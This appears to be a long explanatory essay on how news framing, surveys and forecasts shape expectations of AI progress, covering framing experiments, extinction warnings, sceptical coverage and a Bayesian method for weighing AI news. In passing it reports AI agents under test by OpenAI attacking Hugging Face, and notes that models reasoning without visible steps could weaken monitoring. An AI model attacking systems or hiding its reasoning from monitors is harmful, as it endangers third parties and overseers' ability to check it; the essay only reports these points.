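Researchers isolate the effect of framing by randomly assigning people to read different stories and comparing their answers. The groups should be alike on average in their trust, politics and experience of AI, so any difference in their answers comes from the stories or from chance.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the US, the second 3,000 split between the US and the UK, and the third 4,800 in the US. Participants in the treatment groups saw five headlines, with opening lines, on one theme: existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the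 style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks changes that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
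| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck, so they used a stricter test to decide which results get an asterisk.

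A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not moving. This effect is real but modest. When Hoes and Gilardi used a ten-point scale in their third study, the rise was only about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it could have been due to chance.

The studies showed no consistent sign of distraction. The fall of 0.42 in the second study came closest, but it narrowly failed the stricter test and did not recur in the larger third study. People still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones after reading about extinction.

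These experiments are good evidence against the idea that one alarming story crowds out a reader's other worries. They are weaker evidence about newspapers, because the researchers asked participants about immediate harms, which reminded them of those harms. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page instead of biased hiring software gives readers no such reminder. That effect would be agenda setting, which the experiments weren't designed to detect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open whether talk of extinction diverts research funding or regulators' attention.

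Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up survey. The effect of five headlines may have disappeared by the next day, or months of such headlines may have a much larger effect than Hoes and Gilardi measured.

In an experiment within a nationally representative US survey, people who read about AI as a source of social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of AI alone, including menacing film robots, made no difference. In a German experiment with 862 people, a news-style article that stressed progress raised trust in AI, and machine-like wording raised it further. The humanlike wording common in AI headlines may therefore reduce trust in the technology somewhat.

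### Expectations inside and outside the industry

Experiments like these are a small part of the research. Nearly 60% of the studies in Biały and colleagues' review used ordinary surveys, and 12.4% used survey experiments.

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops AI, put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff. It asked when AI would be able to match a skilled professional on eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, whether or not any company would use it for them. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey report, notes that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that the groups had very different expectations for 2030.

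| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (those with jobs) | Over half |
| Say AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
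| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The researchers calculated the growth rates in the last row by feeding each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy, rather than asking people to forecast growth, so the rates depend on the model as well as on the answers. At 5.4% a year an economy doubles in about 13 years, and at 17.1% in a little over four. By this calculation, even the typical member of the public expects AI to bring an economic boom.

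The 39% excludes people who answered "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% of the adults, depending on the question. Counting them, roughly 31% to 34% of the adults probably expected a Nobel-level discovery. The staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option, so part of the gap comes from how Anthropic ran the two surveys. The adults also came from an opt-in online panel, which misses anyone who doesn't use the internet. None of this comes close to explaining the 52-point gap.

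Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. The researchers think the groups differ in their experience of AI's abilities, not in their theories of the labour market. That seems plausible, since Anthropic's staff build and use the newest models every day. But they also work for a company that benefits if AI turns out to be as powerful as they expect, so journalists who quote them should treat them as sources with a stake in the outcome. Because the two groups agree about the present, the survey can't show which of them is right about 2030.

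Other surveys find that the public expects AI to be powerful but doesn't much like the prospect. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, described surveys of more than 5,000 US adults and 1,000 AI experts. The experts were far more optimistic than the public, who were willing to use AI for daily chores but feared that it would erode human abilities and escape control. In October 2026, an Axios and CivicScience survey of over 7,300 US adults gave a score of 42 on a 100-point index, where lower scores mean more negative views. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that people expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs.

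### The extinction warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The newsletter article *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the post had 104 million views by the next day and that *The Wall Street Journal* covered it within hours. The same person can count as more than one view, but probably few warnings about AI have spread so fast.

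Part of the interest came from the reply by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic. He said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Headlines that said a safety chief agreed with Coxon were therefore accurate. But someone who read only the headline might think that today's chatbots were about to kill people, when Coxon was warning about the superintelligence that companies were racing to build. A resignation shows that a well-informed person believes the danger is serious enough to give up a job over, but it doesn't provide a new test of what any model can do.

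Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called the result a "twilight zone", in which most people find AI only modestly useful while many of the people who build it fear that it could destroy humanity. Both attitudes are reasonable if the first group is judging the models it uses and the second is judging how they will develop. Axios presented no figures for either attitude, but the Anthropic survey also found that the groups agreed about the present and disagreed about the future.

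Morning Consult, the polling company that ran the August survey for Anthropic, asked 7,613 adults the same questions between 17 and 24 September, just over a week after Coxon's post. The share who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% before the coverage to 44% after it, the largest change on any question. The economic growth implied by the median person's answers barely changed, from 5.4% to 5.6%.

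The two surveys can't show whether the warnings convinced one adult in twenty that AI was more powerful than they had thought, because there was no comparison group of Americans who had missed the news about Coxon. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in the same month, and some people may have changed their minds because of new models or something they saw at work.

Even large correlational studies, which compare what people read with what they think, can't show on their own that news changes expectations. If readers of technology news expect more from AI than other people do, the news may have raised their expectations, people who already expected a lot may have chosen to read it, or an interest in gadgets may explain both. In a US panel survey, which questioned the same people more than once, use of technology news predicted how people's support for AI later changed. This makes it less likely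 that their support came first, but an interest in gadgets could still explain both.

There is especially little research on public views of artificial general intelligence, the subject of the most dramatic stories. Biały and colleagues found almost no empirical studies on the topic.

### Do warnings advertise AI?

Some critics think that alarming stories about AI help the companies they seem to attack, because investors and customers may want a share of any product powerful enough that it might end civilisation. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts but treats them as a cause for alarm. Critics also complain that warnings about future AI serve technology companies by distracting from the harm their products do today. In 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI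 doomsday", and *The Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts.

Hoes and Gilardi were testing something else, but their experiments give the advertising argument some support. People who read extinction headlines came to believe that AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, which is at least close to believing that it is powerful. Hoes and Gilardi did not ask whether the headlines made people want to buy AI subscriptions or shares.

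The argument about money is harder to support. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions its central causal claim, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Warnings and investment did grow at the same time, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investment, which sped up development, which made more people worry about extinction. In that case the money would have arrived without the warnings. The paper also cites agreements which suggest that OpenAI wanted to restrict discussion of all kinds of harm, which would be odd if the company saw frightening stories as free publicity. Axios reported in September 2026 that the AI companies were in a panic because they thought the public disliked their technology.

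Many people who give these warnings also have nothing to sell. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company chiefs signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human-level AI leading to an outcome such as human extinction.

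The reply is evidence against the claim that the warnings are only marketing. But sincere experts can be wrong, and companies may still profit from their warnings. The chief executives who signed the statement had products to sell, and a professor's honest warning could impress an investor. To find out whether warnings attract investment, researchers would have to compare investment before and after particular warnings, and separate their effect from that of new models released at about the same time.

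### Lawmakers

Politicians took up the question of whether AI could cause human extinction soon after it became prominent in the news. According to *Big bang, low bar*, it had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the UK held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But scientists and companies could also raise it with governments directly, so this timing is only weak evidence that the press put it on politicians' agendas.

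There is better evidence that stories can change which policies the public wants. In an online experiment about AI's effect on the environment, people who read positive messages became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. Negative messages had the opposite effect on both. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

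## When has coverage understated AI progress?

Stories that play AI down can reach governments too. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The *Financial Times* soon asked whether AI had hit a wall. Two other sceptical stories spread that summer, one about a study of AI reasoning and one about companies' AI pilots. Each was based on a real finding but claimed much more than the finding supported.

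### GPT-5 and the wall

GPT-5's launch did go badly. Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*, called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Calcalistech quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa as saying the improvements were "much more marginal than I thought". *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reported that GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, while xAI's Grok 4 scored 16%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised expectations by likening the model to a PhD adviser on any topic.

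These were fair complaints about one product, but several publications treated them as evidence about the whole field. *New Scientist* wrote that GPT-5's "modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". When Obsolete asked the reporter, Alex Wilkins, for his evidence, he pointed to the first two rows of this table. Obsolete added the third row in its article *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*.

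| Measure | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44% | 86% | A few points more |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
| METR time horizon | 9 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 h 17 min |

Scores on MMLU and HumanEval rose less from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but GPT-4 already scored 86% on MMLU, so GPT-5 couldn't gain another 42 points. On HumanEval, the second improvement was larger when measured by the share of errors removed. GPT-4 failed 33% of the problems, two-thirds fewer than GPT-3, and GPT-5 failed 6.6%, four-fifths fewer than GPT-4.

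METR's time horizon grew 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which Obsolete calls a relative slowdown. But the first increase took 34 months and the second took 29. The time horizon therefore doubled every 6.7 months on average before GPT-4 and every 6.1 months after it, a slight speed-up. In METR's January 2026 estimates, GPT-5's time horizon is about 61 times GPT-4's, although part of that increase falls in the range where Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI.

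GPT-5 probably looked like a small step because people compared it with models that were only a few months old. When GPT-4 came out, most users knew only GPT-3.5. By 2025, rivals were releasing better models almost every month, and OpenAI had spread its progress over several releases. Obsolete suggests that the reasoning model OpenAI announced in December 2024 would have seemed more worthy of the name GPT-5.

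Some sceptical stories also left out qualifications. The *Financial Times* quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, as saying it made sense for people to focus more on AI's applications than on abstract ideas like artificial general intelligence (AGI). It left out his next sentence, in which he said the technologies were "still proceeding very rapidly". According to Obsolete, the paper changed the story after Brundage complained but didn't mention the change in a correction. Futurism's *Long Way to The Top* reported that "the research community isn't convinced" and then cited Marcus, who had been a critic for years.

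Obsolete raises the concern that such stories affected policy, noting that Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China shortly after Sacks's post. The timing doesn't support this example well, because Nvidia had already said in July, before GPT-5 came out, that the government would grant the licences.

In his *New Yorker* article *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the Georgetown computer scientist Cal Newport made the most careful argument for a slowdown. He wrote that companies had improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 mainly through pre-training, in which a larger model learns from more text. When OpenAI tried this again with a model code-named Orion, the gains were disappointing. Companies then turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular tasks or lets it spend more computing time on hard questions. Newport compared pre-training to building a car and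 post-training to tuning it, and said that no amount of tuning would turn a Camry into a Ferrari. If the sceptics were right, he expected "steady but gradual advances" over the next few years.

Newport was right that the method had changed, but he seems to have underestimated the new one. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, estimates that the time horizons of models from 2024 and 2025 doubled about every 3.5 months, twice as fast as before. Its author thinks reinforcement learning, a post-training technique, may explain the difference, and expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% fifteen months later.

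Newport also asked critics how large the market for generative AI would be. The technology analyst Ed Zitron said $50 billion, and Marcus said $50 billion or perhaps $100 billion. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). Zitron's other complaint, that the industry spends far more than it earns, has proved more accurate. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts the company's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter at $10.9 billion.

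### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The study tested them on four puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

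Reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time and began to fail at about eight disks. The models also wrote shorter reasoning when the puzzles became too hard, and giving them the correct procedure didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", though they acknowledged that puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning.

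*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reports that *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* highlighted the warnings about collapse in the study by Shojaee and colleagues, and that some critics took the study as conclusive evidence that the models couldn't really reason. The replication also addressed an error in the original study. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. Under those rules, a boat with three seats can't carry more than five pairs across, but Shojaee and colleagues included larger groups and marked the models wrong for failing.

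When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, it reliably moved 100 pairs in a four-seat boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves work. The impossible puzzles don't explain all of Apple's results, because Claude also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

The failures on the Tower of Hanoi were real, but researchers disagreed about their cause. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the models might run out of room to answer. If a model has to repeat the whole list of moves each time it adds one, and each move takes about ten tokens (pieces of text), seven disks would need about 81,000 tokens. Apple's limit was 64,000. But a model that lists each move only once needs about 10,000 tokens for ten disks.

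Later tests gave this explanation little support. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) concluded that token limits weren't the main cause of failure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) explains the failures more convincingly as an accumulation of small random mistakes. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is 73% with five disks, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten. On a graph, this looks as if the model's reasoning suddenly collapses, even though it is equally good at every move. Few people could write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake either. One of Apple's results fits this explanation less neatly, because Claude made more than 100 correct moves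 on a 10-disk puzzle but went wrong within 50 moves on a 12-disk one.

Checking each move should help if random slips are the problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split the work into single moves and had several model calls vote on each one. It completed a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. This shows that the collapse Apple measured wasn't a fixed limit on what people can do with language models. It doesn't contradict Apple's measurements, because Shojaee and colleagues tested models without this kind of support.

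Individual models may still have trouble with very long lists of moves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests newer models including GPT-5 Pro, still describes a "sharp collapse" when a puzzle requires a model to keep track of too many steps. The mistake in 2025 was to treat this trouble as evidence about reasoning in general. Within 18 months, models were helping to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

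### The 95% of pilots that failed

In August 2025 Fortune reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a study by a group at MIT. It drew on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

According to the study, 60% of organisations had evaluated specialised AI tools for business, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put a tool into production. The 95% that had not includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, one in four put a tool into production. Nearly 40% of organisations reported deploying general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

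Technology shares fell that week, and commentators blamed the study along with a remark by Altman that investors were overexcited about AI. But the study was mainly evidence about how companies buy and introduce software, and it found that employees at most of the companies were using personal AI accounts for work. A headline saying that few companies had put specialised AI tools into production would have been accurate, and consistent with later evidence that AI's effect on finished work lags far behind its test scores.

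### The forecasters' record

Professional forecasters and serious amateurs also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests, predicted how AI and other technologies would develop. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) evaluates the early results.

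The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across the Olympiad and three benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6%.

An unlikely event sometimes happens even when the forecast was sensible. The same improvements in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. But the forecasters weren't simply cautious about technology in general, since they overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

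In April and May 2026 the institute asked a new panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, assuming this happens this century. The panel answered before that summer's mathematical results, and it is far too early to check the forecasts. The earlier underestimates were about tests, so they are only weak evidence that the panel is also wrong about whole occupations.

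Models overtook a more recent forecast within months. *Think Fast* (2026) measured how hard a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, and expressed the results as time horizons, much as METR does. This matters for safety because AI monitoring often relies on reading a model's reasoning. The paper forecast horizons of about seven minutes by 2028. In September 2026, researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on the same tests and guessed that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

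That estimate is shaky because Astra had saturated 10 of the 37 benchmarks, scoring at least 98% on each. The simple calculation on the short-answer tests gave two and a half hours. To get a more plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. One critic thought it unreasonable to assume Astra would score zero on all ten.

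Leaving out the tests on which scores barely varied gave a horizon of 9.2 minutes, still above the forecast for 2028. Estimating a horizon for each benchmark separately gave a lower figure. Only 16 benchmarks had a usable estimate, and the median was two to three minutes, about the same as the pooled estimate for the earlier GPT-5.5. However, this method leaves out the tests Astra had mastered, where it had often improved most. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, so the forecast was probably too slow, but nobody can say by how much.

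Scores on tests designed to be very hard have also risen quickly.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

The first rise took 14 months and the second about 22. The comparisons aren't exact, because Epoch AI revised Tier 4 in the meantime and Fable could use tools on the exam. New benchmarks also tend to start near zero by design. But a faulty answer key probably lowers the exam's scores, and neither of these problems could produce gains of 66 and 92 points on its own.

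Unlike benchmark questions, open problems in mathematics have no answer key that could leak. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four, so this was 16 times the best earlier rate.

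Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results from the previous decade. These figures don't support some people's suggestion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can disprove a conjecture without much new theory. The problems that mathematicians mention most aren't necessarily the hardest or the most useful, so the count is a better measure of the pace of discovery than of its value.

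Some forecasters have since moved their predictions earlier. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters behind it now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The group also puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. The change shows that close observers were surprised, though the new dates may still be wrong.

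Forecasts have also overstated AI's effects, especially on jobs. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI might wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. That period has not ended, but more than a year has passed without job losses close to that scale.

### Gebru and Bender's summer of hype

By September 2026, sceptics had to explain much more than a disappointing chatbot. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, tried to do so in an *MIT Technology Review* essay, *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*. The Japanese edition, *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), lists that summer's big stories, including Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Mythos found software flaws better than most security experts, a series of hacking incidents,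 mathematical breakthroughs, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Gebru and Bender argue that such claims repeatedly turn out to be much smaller when independent experts check them.

Mathematics was one of the main examples MIT Technology Review's writers gave when they called for critical assessment of claims about AI. According to InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), they wrote that mathematicians were at first impressed by OpenAI's announcement about Astra, then found the results less new than they had seemed. Some accused the company of plagiarism. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, suggested that it had used other people's work without proper credit.

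The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came out two months after the essay, rebuts the general claim, since nobody can dismiss the proof as marketing. It doesn't settle the complaint about credit, because a correct proof of one theorem doesn't show that a company properly credited the ideas behind another. Gebru and Bender also cite a statement in which hundreds of mathematicians warned that the industry has a commercial reason to exaggerate, and it still has one.

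Their explanation for why AI does so well in mathematics and programming has held up better. They argue that companies can improve models more easily in these fields because a computer can check the answers. Results since then fit this explanation. The most spectacular ones have come with machine-checked proofs, and when Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. The progress in mathematics and programming is still real, even though easy checking explains it.

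Gebru and Bender also argue that security experts blamed the hacking incidents on negligence rather than on models acting on their own. In the best-known case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. A news analysis, MIT Technology Review's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* (2026), similarly describes a badly trained, defective model rather than one that was too clever. Nothing since has overturned that reading. However, a company can be careless with a very capable model, so carelessness isn't evidence that the model was weak.

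The claim about finding software flaws has gained some support. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume. This is good evidence that AI finds many flaws, but it doesn't show that Mythos is better than most experts. The share of known flaws that attackers use has stayed near 1.4%, so the number they use has grown about as fast as the total (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, Clubic, 2026).

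Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), a Turkish translation of the essay, summarises its argument that phrases like "rogue models" make software sound superhuman and help companies avoid answering for their own actions. That objection would be reasonable even if models were as powerful as their makers say, because people still decide what to build and how to test it. Gebru and Bender go further and call the language a deliberate strategy, but no benchmark or theorem can settle a claim about motives. Benchmarks and theorems also can't settle whether politicians should pay more attention to the effects of data centres on the climate, health, electricity prices and water, as Gebru and Bender ask.

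### Newport's fairy tale

Newport returned to the subject in September 2026, just after Coxon's warning, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligence, because nobody knows how and making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He also says that pursuing it makes the companies reckless, and he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Finally, he argues that AI is much broader than language models, so governments could restrain these two companies without stopping progress elsewhere.

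In 2025 he suggested that AI might not get much better for some time, but by 2026 he was calling for intervention because companies were releasing powerful agents without enough care. He still denies that an extreme outcome is possible, a claim that is much harder to test than one about the next year's products.

In support of his argument, Newport wrote that many of the most impressive AI systems, such as those that drive cars or study proteins, have very little to do with language models. This is true of those systems, but two months later a language model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which weakens his point.

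The main disagreement is about whether models can improve themselves. Newport calls this an old idea from Silicon Valley futurists that lets people avoid the technical details. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's new forecasts rest largely on the judgement that AI is already speeding up the research that produces better AI. But that research still needs people, and even a system that proves famous theorems may be poor at many other things. Newport gave no date by which superintelligence should have appeared if he is wrong, so the rest of his argument remains open.

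## How can a forecaster discount AI news?

News stories have both overstated and understated AI progress, so a forecaster does better to judge each one separately than to discount them all equally. That means asking what the story claims, how much evidence it adds, and what would show that it was wrong. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 is a useful example because the model set a record on a well-documented index and the company made bold claims about science and engineering.

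### Forecast the result, the ability and the effect separately

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the model with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes, designing three working electronic devices, and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (rewriting it so that a computer can check it) in 30 hours. The company also says Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". A newspaper might report these claims under a headline such as "Record-breaking AI to replace financial analysts by 2029".

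As an illustration, a forecaster might give a 95% chance that the record is genuine, a 20% chance that a model with such a record can do most of an analyst's work, and a 10% chance that firms will replace most analysts by 2029 if the model can do that work. Multiplying these (0.95 × 0.2 × 0.1) gives a 1.9% chance that the whole story comes true. Analysts could also lose their jobs to a later model or in a recession, so the forecast for job losses from any cause should be somewhat higher.

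The split also shows which evidence is worth looking for. If outsiders confirmed the record beyond doubt, the chance that the whole story is true would rise only from 1.9% to 2%, but evidence that raised the 20% to 40% would double that chance. Hong's finding that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees is therefore more useful for estimating the 20% than further stories about the record.

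### Weigh the story as evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 5% of the results companies announce are breakthroughs, meaning that a year later, experts will still rank them among the year's most important advances. Suppose also that 95% of breakthroughs and 40% of other results lead to an excited news story. An excited story then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4.

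Out of 1,000 announced results, 50 are breakthroughs. On average, journalists will write excited stories about 47.5 of those and 380 of the other 950. A reader who sees such a story should therefore put the chance of a breakthrough at 47.5 out of 427.5, or 11%.

The calculation is quicker with odds, because the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 2.4 gives about 1 to 8, which is 11% again. Outsiders may then check the result. If real breakthroughs pass such a check 80% of the time and other results pass 10% of the time, passing has a likelihood ratio of 8. It raises the odds to about 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. Failing lowers the probability from 11% to just under 3%.

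The answer depends heavily on the starting probability.

| Before the story | After the story | After an independent check confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 16% |
| 5% | 11% | 50% |
| 20% | 37% | 83% |

To choose the starting probability, a forecaster needs a base rate, the share of similar claims that have turned out true. Famous cases such as GPT-4's bar exam are a poor source, so it is better to list ordinary announcements in one field and record how each turned out. Each field needs its own list, since a claim with a computer-checked proof is much more likely to hold up than a claim that a crystal is new.

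The press covers almost every new model from OpenAI or Google, so a story about one is nearly as likely to appear after a weak result as after a strong one, which puts its likelihood ratio close to 1. The details can still be informative. For example, a weak result is less likely to lead to a story that names an outside tester who reran the benchmark.

Some evidence is so strong that the starting probability barely matters. When Lean accepts the proof of a theorem, for example, the likelihood ratio may be in the thousands. A ratio of 1,000 raises a 5% chance that the theorem is true to 98%. But the ratio is about 1 for the claim that the theorem will change industry, because Lean accepts a valid proof whether or not the theorem is useful.

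### Compare the gain with the trend

A record score is surprising only if it is higher than the usual rate of progress would predict. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, is well suited to checking this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on it and GPT-5 has 150. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's index value to its expected score, and estimates the benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took several of the same tests. The scale has no maximum, so it still works after models reach the top of individual benchmarks.

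In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI put Fable 5.2 at 174 and the previous best model, GPT-6 Astra, at 169. Epoch AI had found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain takes a little over four months. Astra came out in September, 40 to 69 days before Fable 5.2, and the trend would have added only 1.5 to 2.6 points in that time.

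Progress on the index comes in jumps, however, so some records will always beat the average rate. Epoch's data list 12 increases in the record between September 2024 and June 2026, with an average of 2.2 points. The largest was six points, by OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and the next largest was 3.2. By this comparison, Fable 5.2's gain was unusual but not unprecedented.

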